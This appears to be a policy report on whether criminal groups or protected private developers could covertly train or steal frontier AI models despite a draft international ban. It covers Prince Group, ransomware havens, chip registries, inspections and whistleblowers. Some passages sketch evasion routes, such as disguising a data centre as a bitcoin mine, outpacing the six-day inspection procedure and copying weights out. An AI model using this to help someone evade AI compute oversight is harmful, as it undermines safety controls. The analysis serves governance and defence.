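Under Article 8, a private person's conduct counts as the state's if the person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that financing, training and equipping the contra rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for all their abuses. It would have needed "effective control" over the operations in which they committed them. An international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test, "overall control",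 for organised armed groups. Tolerating or paying a group is not enough alone to meet either test.

Hakmeh and colleagues think that groups like LockBit are unlikely to meet Article 8's test. If the NCA's account is right, Evil Corp's operations for Russian agencies probably do meet it, because the agencies ordered them. Evil Corp's ordinary extortion does not, even though the same people carried it out.

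Article 11 covers private conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it, and the court held that this made the militants' acts Iran's own. General approval is not enough. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said it was theoretically possible that patriotic Russian hackers had interfered in American elections, but Hakmeh and colleagues doubt that his statement met the test.

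A host state could use a secret developer's model without meeting either test. If officials ordered the training, Article 8 would probably apply. If they learned of the model afterwards and quietly took a copy, other governments would struggle to prove that the training was the state's own act.

### The Corfu Channel duty and the internet

States also have a duty that applies even if the offender is entirely private. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court ruled that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Albania did not agree to settle the damages until 1992.

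The court inferred Albania's knowledge from the circumstances, rather than assuming that a government knows everything that happens on its territory. Those circumstances included how closely Albania watched the channel and how easily lookouts on the coast could have seen anyone laying mines. Other governments could argue in a similar way that a state knew about a large data centre on its territory. Its officials could hardly claim ignorance of a 100 MW site on the national grid, but they might credibly claim ignorance of a 2 MW site in an ordinary warehouse.

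Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them online. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly allow cyberattacks from their territory. Most states that have published a view, along with the EU and the African Union, treat the duty as legally binding. The United States, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept that it is already part of customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states. Neither does Britain, although it won the case the principle comes from and now suffers such attacks.

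Even supporters of the duty disagree about whether it applies only when a state knows about the attacks or whenever it should have known. They also disagree about whether the state must prevent attacks or only stop those under way. In either case, it must make a reasonable effort within its means, so a poor country that tried and failed would not be in breach.

Russia has shown no sign of investigating most of the cybercrime that comes from its territory, so it would be an obvious candidate for a claim that it has breached the duty. France and Switzerland say that such a breach could justify countermeasures. But Hakmeh and colleagues found that, as of March 2026, no government had explicitly linked a public accusation of a cyberattack to a violation of international law. Governments may fear retaliation, lack evidence they can publish or want freedom for their own operations. Russia can also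 veto action by the UN Security Council.

The duty fits secret AI training less well than it fits ransomware. A ransomware attack harms identifiable victims abroad, but training a model harms nobody until someone uses the model or it escapes control, so a host state could say that it had violated no one's rights. Other governments could cite environmental law, which requires states to take care that activities on their territory do not cause serious damage abroad, but they would then have to show that the model was dangerous. A treaty banning the training itself would remove the need to show this, but it would bind only the states that joined.

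### Would such a group train a model?

Ransomware groups have the secrecy and protection a secret developer would want, but little reason to train a frontier model. They use AI to make attacks cheaper, and existing models already do that. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said hackers were combining publicly available attack software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's own computers.

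The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no capability beyond what a typical attacker could already get. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

Money would also be a problem. A very successful group could afford the $30 million worth of chips needed for a month-long run of 10^24 FLOP. But a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would need $3 billion worth of chips, more than three and a half times what all the world's ransomware groups together received in 2025.

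Training AI models would also make these groups easier to find. They survive by renting servers under false names and moving when the police get close. A cluster of 1,000 chips would be much harder to move, so the group would depend more on its host state's protection. Few criminal groups have their own computing sites, although Prince Group, an alleged criminal conglomerate, has had some.

These incentives could change if a ban removed the best open-weight models from circulation, or if a host state hired criminals to build a frontier model. In the second case, the state would presumably supply the chips and electricity, and the group would be little more than a government contractor.

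### Stealing a finished model

A ransomware group is more likely to steal a frontier model than to build one, because it already breaks into companies and copies their files. No such group is publicly known to have stolen a leading company's newest model. Models can also leak without a break-in. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing them with selected researchers.

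Arcee's Trinity Large gives an idea of the size of the files. In 16-bit format, each of its 400 billion parameters takes up two bytes:

400 billion × 2 bytes = 800 GB

Copying Arcee's 800 GB model takes less than two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000 in total, have enough memory to run it, though Arcee needed 2,048 newer chips to train it. A leading company's model may be several times larger, but stealing and running it would still be far cheaper than training one.

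The size of the file also gives the company a chance to stop a theft. If it limited outgoing data from the computers that hold the model to ten megabits per second, the same copy would take more than a week, which would give security staff time to notice. A corrupt employee might get around such a limit, so the company would also have to restrict who could access the weights.

The groups could also demand a ransom from a stolen model's developer in return for not publishing it and deleting their copies, though the developer could not check that they had deleted them. LockBit's victims paid for the same promise. A group could instead give the model to Russian intelligence services in return for continued protection, as Conti's members allegedly did with stolen files.

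A limit on training would not cover the theft of a model, because the thieves would not have trained anything. Governments would need separate rules on how companies protect their existing models. They would have to enforce those rules in the countries where the companies operate and where, unlike in Russia, they can send inspectors.

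## Prince Group: an alleged criminal conglomerate with its own computing sites

Prince Group, a conglomerate in Cambodia, allegedly owned some of the world's largest bitcoin-mining sites, whereas ransomware groups mostly rent their servers. Ransomware groups in Russia are safe from foreign police, but Cambodia is a small country that could not easily ignore pressure from bigger ones. American prosecutors accuse Prince Group's founder, Chen Zhi, of building it on online fraud and forced labour. He denies all charges, and there is no public record of a verdict against him. If the prosecutors are right, a criminal group has already bought, housed and powered as many machines as a large AI data centre holds, although those machines could not have trained an AI model.

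### The compounds and the charges

In a scam compound, criminals hold workers behind high walls and make them defraud strangers online. Recruiters lure many of the workers with offers of ordinary jobs. In the most common fraud, known as pig-butchering, a worker befriends someone by text message, persuades them to invest in cryptocurrency through a fake website, and disappears with the money. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminals were forcing about 100,000 people in Cambodia to run scams.

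Chen was born in China in 1987, moved to Cambodia in his early twenties and founded Prince Group in 2015, according to The Wire China's *Prince Group's China and U.S. Connections* (2025). Prosecutors allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) that the group built and ran at least ten compounds under his direction. They describe a ledger that recorded which fraud took place in each part of one compound, and two facilities where 1,250 phones controlled 76,000 social media accounts.

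Prosecutors published the indictment on 14 October 2025. On the same day, the United States imposed sanctions on 146 people and companies linked to the group, and Britain announced its own. Most of the 117 affiliated businesses on the American list were offshore companies with no apparent real activity, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks*. Prosecutors also asked a court to let the government keep 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion.

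The table lists the allegations alongside the replies from Chen, his lawyers and a spokesperson, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026). As far as is publicly known, no court has decided any of these points.

| Issue | What the US government alleges | What Chen's side replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and forced labour | Chen directed the compounds and approved violence | He denies all charges; many allegations are "provably and obviously false" |
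| Source of the bitcoin | Fraud, with newly mined coins mixed in to hide it | The government has not linked the coins to any crime |
| How the government got it | Prosecutors will not say | Hackers stole it in 2020, and the government must explain how it obtained stolen coins |

### Thirty million dollars a day

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's filing about the bitcoin, *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025), an executive boasted in 2022 that Prince Group had earned over $30 million a day in 2018 from scams and related crimes. That would be about $11 billion a year. The executive was probably exaggerating, because the complaint also cites recent estimates that Cambodia's whole scam industry makes $12.5 billion to $19 billion a year, and Prince Group alone would have earned more than half of that several years earlier. Judging by internal documents that prosecutors describe, the group's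 lawful businesses brought in at most several hundred million dollars a year.

Although the two sides dispute where the bitcoin came from, it is better evidence of wealth because anyone can see it on the currency's public ledger. It was worth about $3.5 billion in December 2020. Most of the $15 billion came from the later rise in bitcoin's price, and by March 2026 the coins were worth about $9 billion. At 2025 prices, even $3.5 billion would pay for the 100,000 H100s that could perform 10^26 FLOP in a month. If the executive's boast was true, one day of Prince Group's income could have paid for the 1,000 H100s needed to reach the draft agreement's limit.

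### A mining business on the scale of Colossus

Bitcoin miners run machines that make trillions of guesses a second at the answer to a mathematical puzzle. The network rewards correct answers with new coins, so income depends on having many machines and cheap electricity. Prosecutors link Prince Group to two mining businesses. One, Lubian, had sites in China and Iran and was for a time the world's sixth-largest mining operation. The other, Warp Data, was based in Laos and had a subsidiary in Texas.

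Chen allegedly told others that in mining "the profit is considerable because there is no cost". Prosecutors take this to mean that he paid for the mining with stolen money. Between November 2022 and March 2023, Warp Data received over $60 million from a company that also paid for a Rolex watch and a Picasso.

Prosecutors do not state how many machines the businesses had, but their tracing allows a rough estimate. Between 24 April and 28 December 2020, one Lubian wallet directly received 11,116 newly mined bitcoin. The whole network created about 238,500 in that time, so Lubian's share was:

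11,116 ÷ 238,500 ≈ 4.7%

Miners worldwide were then making about 120 million trillion guesses a second. A common machine from 2019 made about 50 trillion and drew about 2.2 kW. Lubian would therefore have needed:

0.047 × 120 million trillion ÷ 50 trillion ≈ 113,000 machines

113,000 × 2.2 kW ≈ 250 MW

This is nearly twice the 139 MW that the first 100,000 chips at xAI's Colossus used. The true figure could be higher if Lubian had older machines, or lower if other miners contributed some of the computing power. Lubian spread its machines over several sites, and mining was legal in China until 2021, so it did not have to hide all of them. The estimate still suggests that Lubian's owners could easily have found electricity and buildings for 1,000 AI chips, which need about 2 MW with cooling.

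### Why mining machines cannot train a model

Bitcoin miners use chips that can do only one calculation, so nobody could convert Lubian's machines to AI training.

| | Bitcoin mining | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Repeat one fixed calculation | Multiply large tables of numbers and need a lot of fast memory |
| Network | An ordinary internet connection, because the machines work separately | Very fast links, because the chips constantly exchange results |
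| A fault | Costs the income from one machine | Can stop the whole run until staff restart it from a saved copy |
| Power | About 2–3.5 kW per machine | About 10 kW for a server with eight H100s |
| Skills | Bulk buying, electrical work, repairs | The same, plus software engineering and research |

A criminal group would find the skills in the last row the hardest to acquire. Forced labour may work for scripted fraud, but captive engineers could easily sabotage a training run without their guards noticing. Prince Group would therefore have needed willing specialists, but no AI researchers appear in the published allegations.

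The sites are easier to reuse. In 2024 the American mining company Core Scientific agreed to refit about 200 MW of its capacity for AI chips belonging to CoreWeave, a cloud company that had also begun as a cryptocurrency miner. Core Scientific had to install new cooling and networks, but it already had land and a grid connection, which often take the longest to get. A criminal group with a mining site would have the same advantages, and neighbours and electricity companies would already be used to a noisy building that draws a lot of power.

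China's experience suggests that a lot of bitcoin mining can continue under a ban. After the government banned mining in 2021, China's share of world mining fell to zero that July and August in data from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. By September it was back above 20%, probably using more than a gigawatt of power, and the Centre concluded that substantial mining was continuing underground. The Centre located miners by where their internet connections appeared to be, so the exact share is uncertain. Miners can hide in hundreds of small sites, while an AI developer normally has to keep its chips together.

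If a developer pretends that its data centre is a bitcoin mine, an inspector can check its claimed income, because mining leaves a public record of new coins. With efficient machines, a 2 MW site should have earned about 1.5 bitcoin a month in late 2025. An owner who could not show payments of about that size from a mining pool, a group of miners who share their rewards, would need to explain why. A determined owner might obtain coins elsewhere, so inspectors should still look inside the building even if the wallet seems plausible.

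### Connecting the wallets to people

Bitcoin's ledger records every payment but not who controls each address, so investigators had to find the names elsewhere. Chen allegedly kept records of 25 addresses and the phrases that unlocked them, and a chart of how coins had moved between wallets. One address had the note "Lubian.com". Three others had spent coins jointly with it, which normally means the same person controls them all.

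Some transfers appeared to serve only to hide where the money came from. In one example, coins from a mining pool went to 22 addresses, were recombined in one and then moved to Chen's wallets. Coins from a cryptocurrency exchange took a similar route through 27 addresses, at similar times and in similar amounts, as if to make them look like mining income. New coins usually make up more than 80% of what a mining operation's addresses receive, but at Lubian they made up only 30%.

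Bank records tied companies to named directors. In January 2019 the director of one company told an American bank that the company expected deposits of about $2 million a month, but it received about $28 million in February. Another company with the same director gave the same forecast and received about $22.5 million in one month the next year. The bank announced in 2023 that it would close, and in 2024 it settled with regulators over alleged failures to monitor transactions.

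Investigators linked Chen to the alleged fraud by tracing victims' payments. In the summer of 2021, a Californian sent scammers more than $400,000 in cryptocurrency. Over $350,000 of it then passed through other addresses to one that Chen was allegedly monitoring. If a secret AI developer had no victims, investigators might have no reason to start looking for it. But once they had a suspect, they could use the same methods to connect a company that bought chips to its real owner.

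### Ten years in the open

Prince Group had a high public profile. The Record's *Alleged cyber scam kingpin arrested, extradited to China* describes it as one of Cambodia's most prominent businesses, with interests in property, banking, entertainment and an airline. A photograph in Khaosod English's *Prince Group Chairman Chen Zhi Arrested and Deported to China* (2026) shows Hun Sen, then prime minister, receiving a group of investors that included Chen in Phnom Penh in April 2022. Press reports also describe Chen as an official adviser to Hun Sen and to his son and successor, Hun Manet.

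The FBI knew about some of the scamming years before the indictment. In 2022 it broke up a New York money-laundering network and identified 259 Americans who had lost $18 million to scammers at Prince Group's Jin Bei compound. Yet in April 2023 Chen travelled to the United States on a diplomatic passport. Prosecutors allege that a senior foreign official, for whom Chen had bought luxury watches worth millions of dollars, helped him get the passport. American investigators may not yet have had enough evidence to arrest him, or may not have connected him to the compound.

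The group allegedly had an executive in charge of "risk control", who monitored investigations and bargained with officials. Other executives paid for advance warning of raids. Insiders had reason to fear the group. In 2024, when a finance employee fled with some of its money, an executive told Chen that "the mafia and government" were ready to help find the employee. An insider who informed on the group would have little use for a reward without a safe way out of the country.

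### China gets Chen, and America keeps the bitcoin

Cambodia arrested Chen on 6 January 2026, 84 days after the sanctions, and sent him to China. Its interior ministry said China had requested this after a joint investigation lasting months, and that Chen had lost his Cambodian citizenship (Reuters, *Cambodia arrests, extradites alleged scam tycoon Chen Zhi to China*, 2026). Two days after the arrest, Cambodia's central bank put Prince Bank into liquidation (Seoung, *National Bank Liquidates Prince Bank After Tycoon Extradition*, 2026).

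China then took custody of more of the group's alleged leaders. In April it received Li Xiong, a former chairman of Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company that the US Treasury accuses of laundering at least $4 billion. Sasipornkarn (2026) reported in *Cambodia* that Chinese state television called him a core member of Chen's gang. Another associate, Liu Ren, followed in June, according to *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia* (Zhang, 2026).

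Chinese authorities formally arrested Chen on 6 July. Chinese prosecutors have since added a charge of intentional injury, which can carry the death penalty, according to *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026). American prosecutors still want to try him but have little prospect of doing so soon.

Other governments pursued the assets. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Arrest Three Singaporeans in Money Laundering Investigation* (2026) describes an investigation that began in 2024. In October 2025 officers seized or froze more than S$150 million in property, including a yacht and 11 cars, but Chen and his associates were abroad.

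Somebody took the bitcoin from Lubian in December 2020 and left it almost untouched until June 2024, when it moved to new wallets. The US government revealed in October 2025 that it held the coins. A Chinese state cybersecurity agency suspects that American government hackers took them. Other theories are that an insider or an independent hacker did. In March 2026 Chen's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case. MDF Law's *Prince Group and Chen Zhi’s $15 Billion Bitcoin Seizure Under Fire* reports that they argued, among other things, that prosecutors had misidentified images. Prosecutors replied that Chen had no right to make the request. Dozens of others also claim the bitcoin, including victims of terrorism who say that Lubian mined it in Iran with the Iranian government's support.

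Prosecutors say Prince Group's scams continued until 2025, so losing the coins did not put it out of business. Seizure would do even less to stop an AI developer that kept spare copies of its model. A government could do more damage by seizing the chips, but it would need the host state's help.

### Where the scammers went

Cambodia closed scam compounds in 2026, and more than 1,400 Indonesians asked their embassy for help to leave the country. The Cambodian government said it hoped to shut every scam centre by the end of April, but police were still raiding one in the capital in March, two months after Chen's extradition.

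Earlier crackdowns had mostly displaced the scam industry. In April 2025 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reported in *Inflection Point* that scam groups were shifting to remoter parts of Southeast Asia and expanding into Africa, South America and the Pacific. UNODC attributed this partly to ordinary growth and partly to groups wanting alternatives in case of further raids. Its regional representative, Benedikt Hofmann, said the industry's roots "simply migrate". The report predates Chen's arrest, so it cannot show where Prince Group's own people went. The group did have a foothold abroad, since a company that Chen allegedly controlled held a 99-year lease on an island in Palau.

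Its financial network also seems to have adapted. In June 2026 the United States sanctioned another nine people and 26 entities, and proposed extending its ban on Huione to a company called H-Pay and any successor, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*.

A scam team needs only phones, laptops and an internet connection, so it can move in a day. An AI developer would have to dismantle its cluster, ship it past customs and find another site with enough power and cooling. Raids would therefore disrupt training more than fraud, at least until the model was finished.

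### Why Cambodia did not act sooner

**Incapacity** explains little about Chen himself, because Cambodia was able to investigate him jointly with China, revoke his citizenship, arrest him and, two days after the arrest, put his bank into liquidation. It better explains why some compounds survived, since a poor country may struggle to raid hundreds of buildings and look after the workers it frees.

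**Corruption** fits the American allegations best. Prosecutors allege that executives bribed individual officials with money, watches and a yacht worth more than $3 million. But the prosecutors do not name the officials, and their most detailed examples involve China's police and intelligence ministries, so these examples do not show how far corruption reached inside Cambodia's government.

Proving **complicity** would require evidence that the Cambodian state knowingly protected the business. Chen's closeness to two prime ministers may be a sign of this, but it could also reflect his importance as an investor. The complaint quotes a May 2025 report by Jacob Sims of the Humanity Research Consultancy, which calls the industry "state-abetted" in its title. Amnesty International, which identified 53 compounds in Cambodia that year, found that police had failed to investigate or close most of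 them. In one case from the American filings, police found two missing people inside a Prince Group compound, and an executive assured Chen he would handle it.

The evidence suggests that officials tolerated the compounds for years, partly because of corruption. They could hardly have overlooked walled compounds that housed thousands of people. It is not publicly known whether national leaders ordered the police to leave the compounds alone. A foreign government would find it even harder to tell whether national leaders were protecting a secret AI project, because a 2 MW data centre has no captives who might escape and describe it.

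### Pressure on a small state

Cambodia had much more to lose than Russia by protecting an offender. The United States is Cambodia's largest export market, and Cambodian banks hold most of their deposits in dollars, so American financial sanctions are a serious threat. China is also one of Cambodia's major lenders and trading partners. Russia was already under heavy sanctions and can veto action by the UN Security Council. It does not extradite its citizens, whereas Cambodia took away Chen's citizenship.

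*Cambodia extradites suspected crypto scam boss to China* (Bahgat, 2026) reported that the handover followed months of international pressure. It is hard to tell whose pressure mattered most. American sanctions may have turned Chen from an asset into a liability for Cambodia, while China's request gave Cambodia a way to get rid of him without sending him to an American court. If Prince Group had been paying Chinese police and intelligence officers, China may also have wanted to get Chen first so that he could not identify them in a Brooklyn court.

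The same pressure had been available for years before anyone used it fully, and it then took 84 days to work, nearly three times as long as a month-long training run. Other governments would have to warn a small host country as soon as they suspected a project, while the country could still cut off the electricity or stop the chips at customs.

They would also have to agree beforehand on who takes custody of the developer. Cambodia handed Chen to China at China's request, which left the United States with an indictment it could not bring to trial. A powerful state that took custody of an AI developer this way might also get the model. An agreement could require the host country to let inspectors from several countries seize the chips and destroy every copy of the model they find, before the host extradites the people who know how to rebuild it.

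## How a draft ban on superintelligence would reach private developers

Governments improvised their response to Prince Group, and the suspect ended up in one country and the bitcoin in another. The draft agreement of November 2025 would settle some such matters in advance. Scher and colleagues wrote it mainly with governments in mind, but many of its rules would apply to private companies. Its provisions on force cover "a State or other actor", which could mean a company, a sect or a criminal group.

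Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would keep registers, coordinate monitoring and update the technical limits, and either Council member could veto its decisions. Neither body would have police, so member states would have to pass and enforce laws against banned training.

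### Who would enforce each rule

The table shows who would act against three kinds of private developer. The last column applies if the protecting state has joined the agreement, and the middle column applies if it has not.

| Measure | Company in a member country | Firm in a non-member country | Group protected by a member state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration above 16 H100-equivalents | National authorities require a declaration and search for missing chips | Intelligence agencies look for the site from outside | Other members' agencies check the host's register |
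| Monitoring from 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors approve the run on site | Nobody, unless the firm rents monitored chips in a member country | The same inspectors, if the host declares the site |
| Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Police and prosecutors | Members prosecute their own people who helped | The Council can find the host in breach |
| Chip tracking | The CTB approves each transfer | Members normally refuse to sell | The CTB can refuse transfers to the host |
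| Research limits | A national agency imposes penalties | Members penalise their own people and firms for helping | The Council can demand more monitoring |
| Whistleblower protection | National authorities protect the informant | Members offer asylum | Members offer asylum |
| Inspections | National police, usually with a warrant | Only with the host's consent | The Council orders one, and the host must open the site within 24 hours |
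| Protective actions | Rarely needed, because police can act | Any member, starting with sanctions if time allows | The same |

### Registering the chips

Under the draft, anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or one network would have to declare them and keep them in a monitored facility. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, that is about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely.

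Scher and colleagues suggest a timetable that starts with the largest clusters. For their training times, they assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak speed, which is two and a half times as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic at 40% assumed in the earlier estimates.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Under monitoring by | Time for the smallest such cluster to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
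| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls just before the smallest cluster in its group could finish a banned run that began on the first day. Larger clusters would finish sooner. A cluster of 5,000 chips, for example, would need little more than two days but might stay unmonitored until day 10. The timetable also conflicts with the treaty text, which gives members 120 days to register every covered cluster. The 120-day schedule is probably more realistic, because Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

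After that, a member would have to give the CTB 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, even within the country. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. Current export controls are less strict and apply only to chips that cross a border.

### Watching the companies

A company that wanted to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing. The company could use only techniques on an approved list, and the CTB could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

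A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. This would restrict developers who improve an open-weight model instead of training their own from scratch. Arcee used 1,152 H100s for two months to post-train Trinity Large. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in two and a half days, so a similar project would almost certainly exceed the limit.

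Members could also place auditors inside companies that used to do AI research. In *Preventing covert ASI development in countries within our agreement*, a November 2025 post for MIRI, Scher imagines OpenAI turning into a company that only builds products from existing models, with a few American and Chinese auditors on site. Each American nuclear power plant already has two resident government inspectors. Auditors who talked to staff every day would be more likely than visiting inspectors to notice a hidden run that used 1% of a company's chips. But they would not be present at a new company that a billionaire had set up to carry out a hidden run.

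The research limits are the least developed part of the draft, but they matter because small groups can do useful research with very few chips. Scher guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped work, progress in frontier methods would fall to about a third of its current rate. Governments could keep track of 500 people, but far more people could do what Arcee did, which was to pass 10^24 FLOP largely by copying published methods.

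Scher also assumed that humans still did most AI research, and expected verification to become harder if AI systems took over more of it, because watching people would then reveal less.

MIRI's team admits it does not yet have a good, specific definition of the research it wants to restrict. Governments can negotiate with each other over a vague rule, but a court should not imprison a researcher for breaking one. The restrictions may also conflict with free-speech law. The draft's main American precedent is a 1946 law that makes certain nuclear information secret even if a private person discovers it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.

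### Hosts outside the agreement, and hosts that protect a developer

The coalition's main measure against a firm in a non-member country would be refusing to sell it chips. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from such countries and paying former AI developers to work on safer research, which would make them more expensive to recruit. The import bans would hurt a company that wanted customers but would not affect a developer who meant to keep the model private.

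If a member state protected a group, other members could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Each country would face at most 20 a year. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, had a similar limit of 18 a year, but its inspections covered declared bases rather than suspected secret sites. The cap would not restrict a government's searches of companies on its own territory.

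The Council would have to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block any of them. A developer with allies in either government might therefore be safer from inspection than one in a small country. The US federal government's attempt to have the case over xAI's turbines dismissed suggests that a government can try to protect a developer even in public, although the courts rejected that attempt.

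The procedure is quick by the standards of arms control. A member accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Even if the Council decided immediately, this could take six days. 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about half that time. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site during the last 24 hours, but this would not stop anyone from copying the model over the internet.

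The draft offers informants more than most existing laws do. It covers suppliers, contractors and relatives as well as employees, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and promises asylum and safe travel. An insider at a group like Prince Group would need these protections. The draft also forbids retaliatory criminal action against informants, but it doesn't say whether they could still be prosecuted for their own part in the training. An engineer who could face a long sentence might therefore stay silent, as Aum's killers did.

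The draft offers informants no reward. Scher and colleagues considered payments but worried that governments would see this as paying citizens to betray their own countries. That concern is much weaker when the offender is a private company, since the informant would be helping the state. Members could therefore pay for reports about private developers and offer only protection to people who report on governments.

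### Could a drug cartel build superintelligence?

A reader of MIRI's November 2025 post asked how the agreement would stop a Latin American drug cartel. The reader argued that cartels are rich and already take an interest in unusual technology and weapons. The reader also expected that a ban would leave many chips with no legal use, and that a surprisingly large number of AI researchers would be ready to defect. If everyone else had stopped, a cartel might see superintelligence as a way to gain a decisive advantage. The reader doubted that governments would recognise cartels as something like states and let them sign the agreement.

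In reply, a member of the team called this a "non-trivial problem" and said cartels were an interesting case study, but rejected the premise about unused chips. The agreement would let owners keep running existing models on monitored chips, so most chips would still have a legal use and a price. Coalition countries would also act against smuggling. The member added that few people know how to develop frontier models, and that those tempted to defect would face pressure from colleagues and friends, as well as measures like those used against terrorist recruitment. The team also promised a post on countries outside the agreement, but that post does not discuss cartels.

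The reply is persuasive when applied to a frontier model. Aum's scientists failed at much of what they tried, and Prince Group, despite its alleged wealth, had no known AI researchers.

The reply is less persuasive about a model that merely breaks the ban. A legal market would leave fewer chips idle, but it would also give buyers an innocent explanation for their purchases. The reply also underestimates ideology. Social pressure stops people who care what other researchers think, but defectors might be people who believe the ban is wrong. They would be more likely to work for a rich sympathiser than for a cartel, so wealthy individuals are a better test of the agreement than criminal groups.

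### How long the escaped chips would need

Scher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape tracking, and says that nobody knows the true number. Some owners would hide chips before the agreement took effect, and others might modify gaming hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips. If each is treated as one H100, inspectors would have found 99.95% of them at Scher's lower figure and about 97.5% at the upper one.

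The lower figure looks optimistic given how many chips have been smuggled. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 to 1 million H100s had reached China illegally by late 2025, and Epoch AI's later estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents falls within that range. Governments would search much harder for smuggled chips under a ban, but they would have to recover nearly all of them to get down to 10,000. Scher expects the number to fall over time as chips break, though he knows of no good estimate of how fast.

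No single developer would hold all the missing chips. The table shows how long a developer would take to train a model with different shares of them, assuming the chips were in one cluster and ran without interruption at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Chips one developer holds | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1% of the lower guess) | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
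| 1,000 (10% of the lower guess) | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 5,000 (1% of the upper guess) | 6 days | 2 months | 19 months |
| 50,000 (10% of the upper guess) | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months |

If the lower guess for the number of missing chips is right, a private developer could break the ban but would be unlikely to get near the frontier, since the leading models of 2026 probably took more than 10^27 FLOP to train. If the upper guess is right, a developer with a tenth of the missing chips, or 50,000, could reach 10^26 FLOP in two months. But that many chips need about 100 MW with cooling, and satellite images could probably reveal a site of that size.

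### Rating the countermeasures

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) rates several ways to catch developers who avoid registration. He finds that training spread over many small sites could exceed every legal limit now in force or proposed. He therefore recommends four measures that do not depend on spotting a large data centre.

| Measure | Against private actors | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
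|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration based on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement and are not based on any trial of the measures. The pattern is still plausible, because a state can falsify its own registry and imprison an informant, while a company can do neither without help. A private group that a state protects would be closer to the second column than the first.

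Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as only somewhat useful for finding chips within a country, whatever the size of the cluster, but very useful for checking on other governments. The gap is partly because a national authority that can read sales records and search buildings depends less on informants. But earlier cases also suggest caution about relying on whistleblowers, because dozens of people at Volkswagen could have told regulators about the emissions-cheating software and for years none did.

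Rewards might change that. Rahman wants to reward people who report unauthorised training, using the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act as a model. The Senate has passed that bill, which would pay informants a share of export fines. Extending it to training runs would also cover employees who report a project that uses legally bought chips.

### Are large private purchases easy to detect?

Rahman also argues that when private buyers in market economies spend millions to billions of dollars on hardware, the purchases are "easily detectable". The smuggling cases suggest that such purchases can be detected, but not easily or quickly. Suppliers and officials noticed some of the warning signs, but in the Supermicro-linked and Earthmade cases, prosecutors made charges public more than two years after the alleged schemes began, although each involved hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

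Speed matters more than the final result. Suppose investigators would uncover half of all illegal purchases within two years (730 days), and that the chance of discovery was the same every day. The chance of discovering one within t days of delivery would be:

1 − 0.5^(t ÷ 730)

For a 30-day run on 1,000 H100s, that is about 3%. With only 100 chips, the run would take ten months and the figure would be about 25%. Limiting the supply of chips therefore helps even when some chips evade the limits, because a developer with fewer chips needs longer, which gives investigators more time.

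The claim would be more accurate under the draft agreement than it is today, because the CTB would have to approve each transfer in advance. In the Supermicro-linked case, the intermediary allegedly had nowhere to use the hardware it was ordering, so an inspector who asked for the data centre's address could have stopped the sale. Advance approval would not help with chips that buyers had acquired before the agreement began.

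### Other ways to check, and a plan based on sabotage

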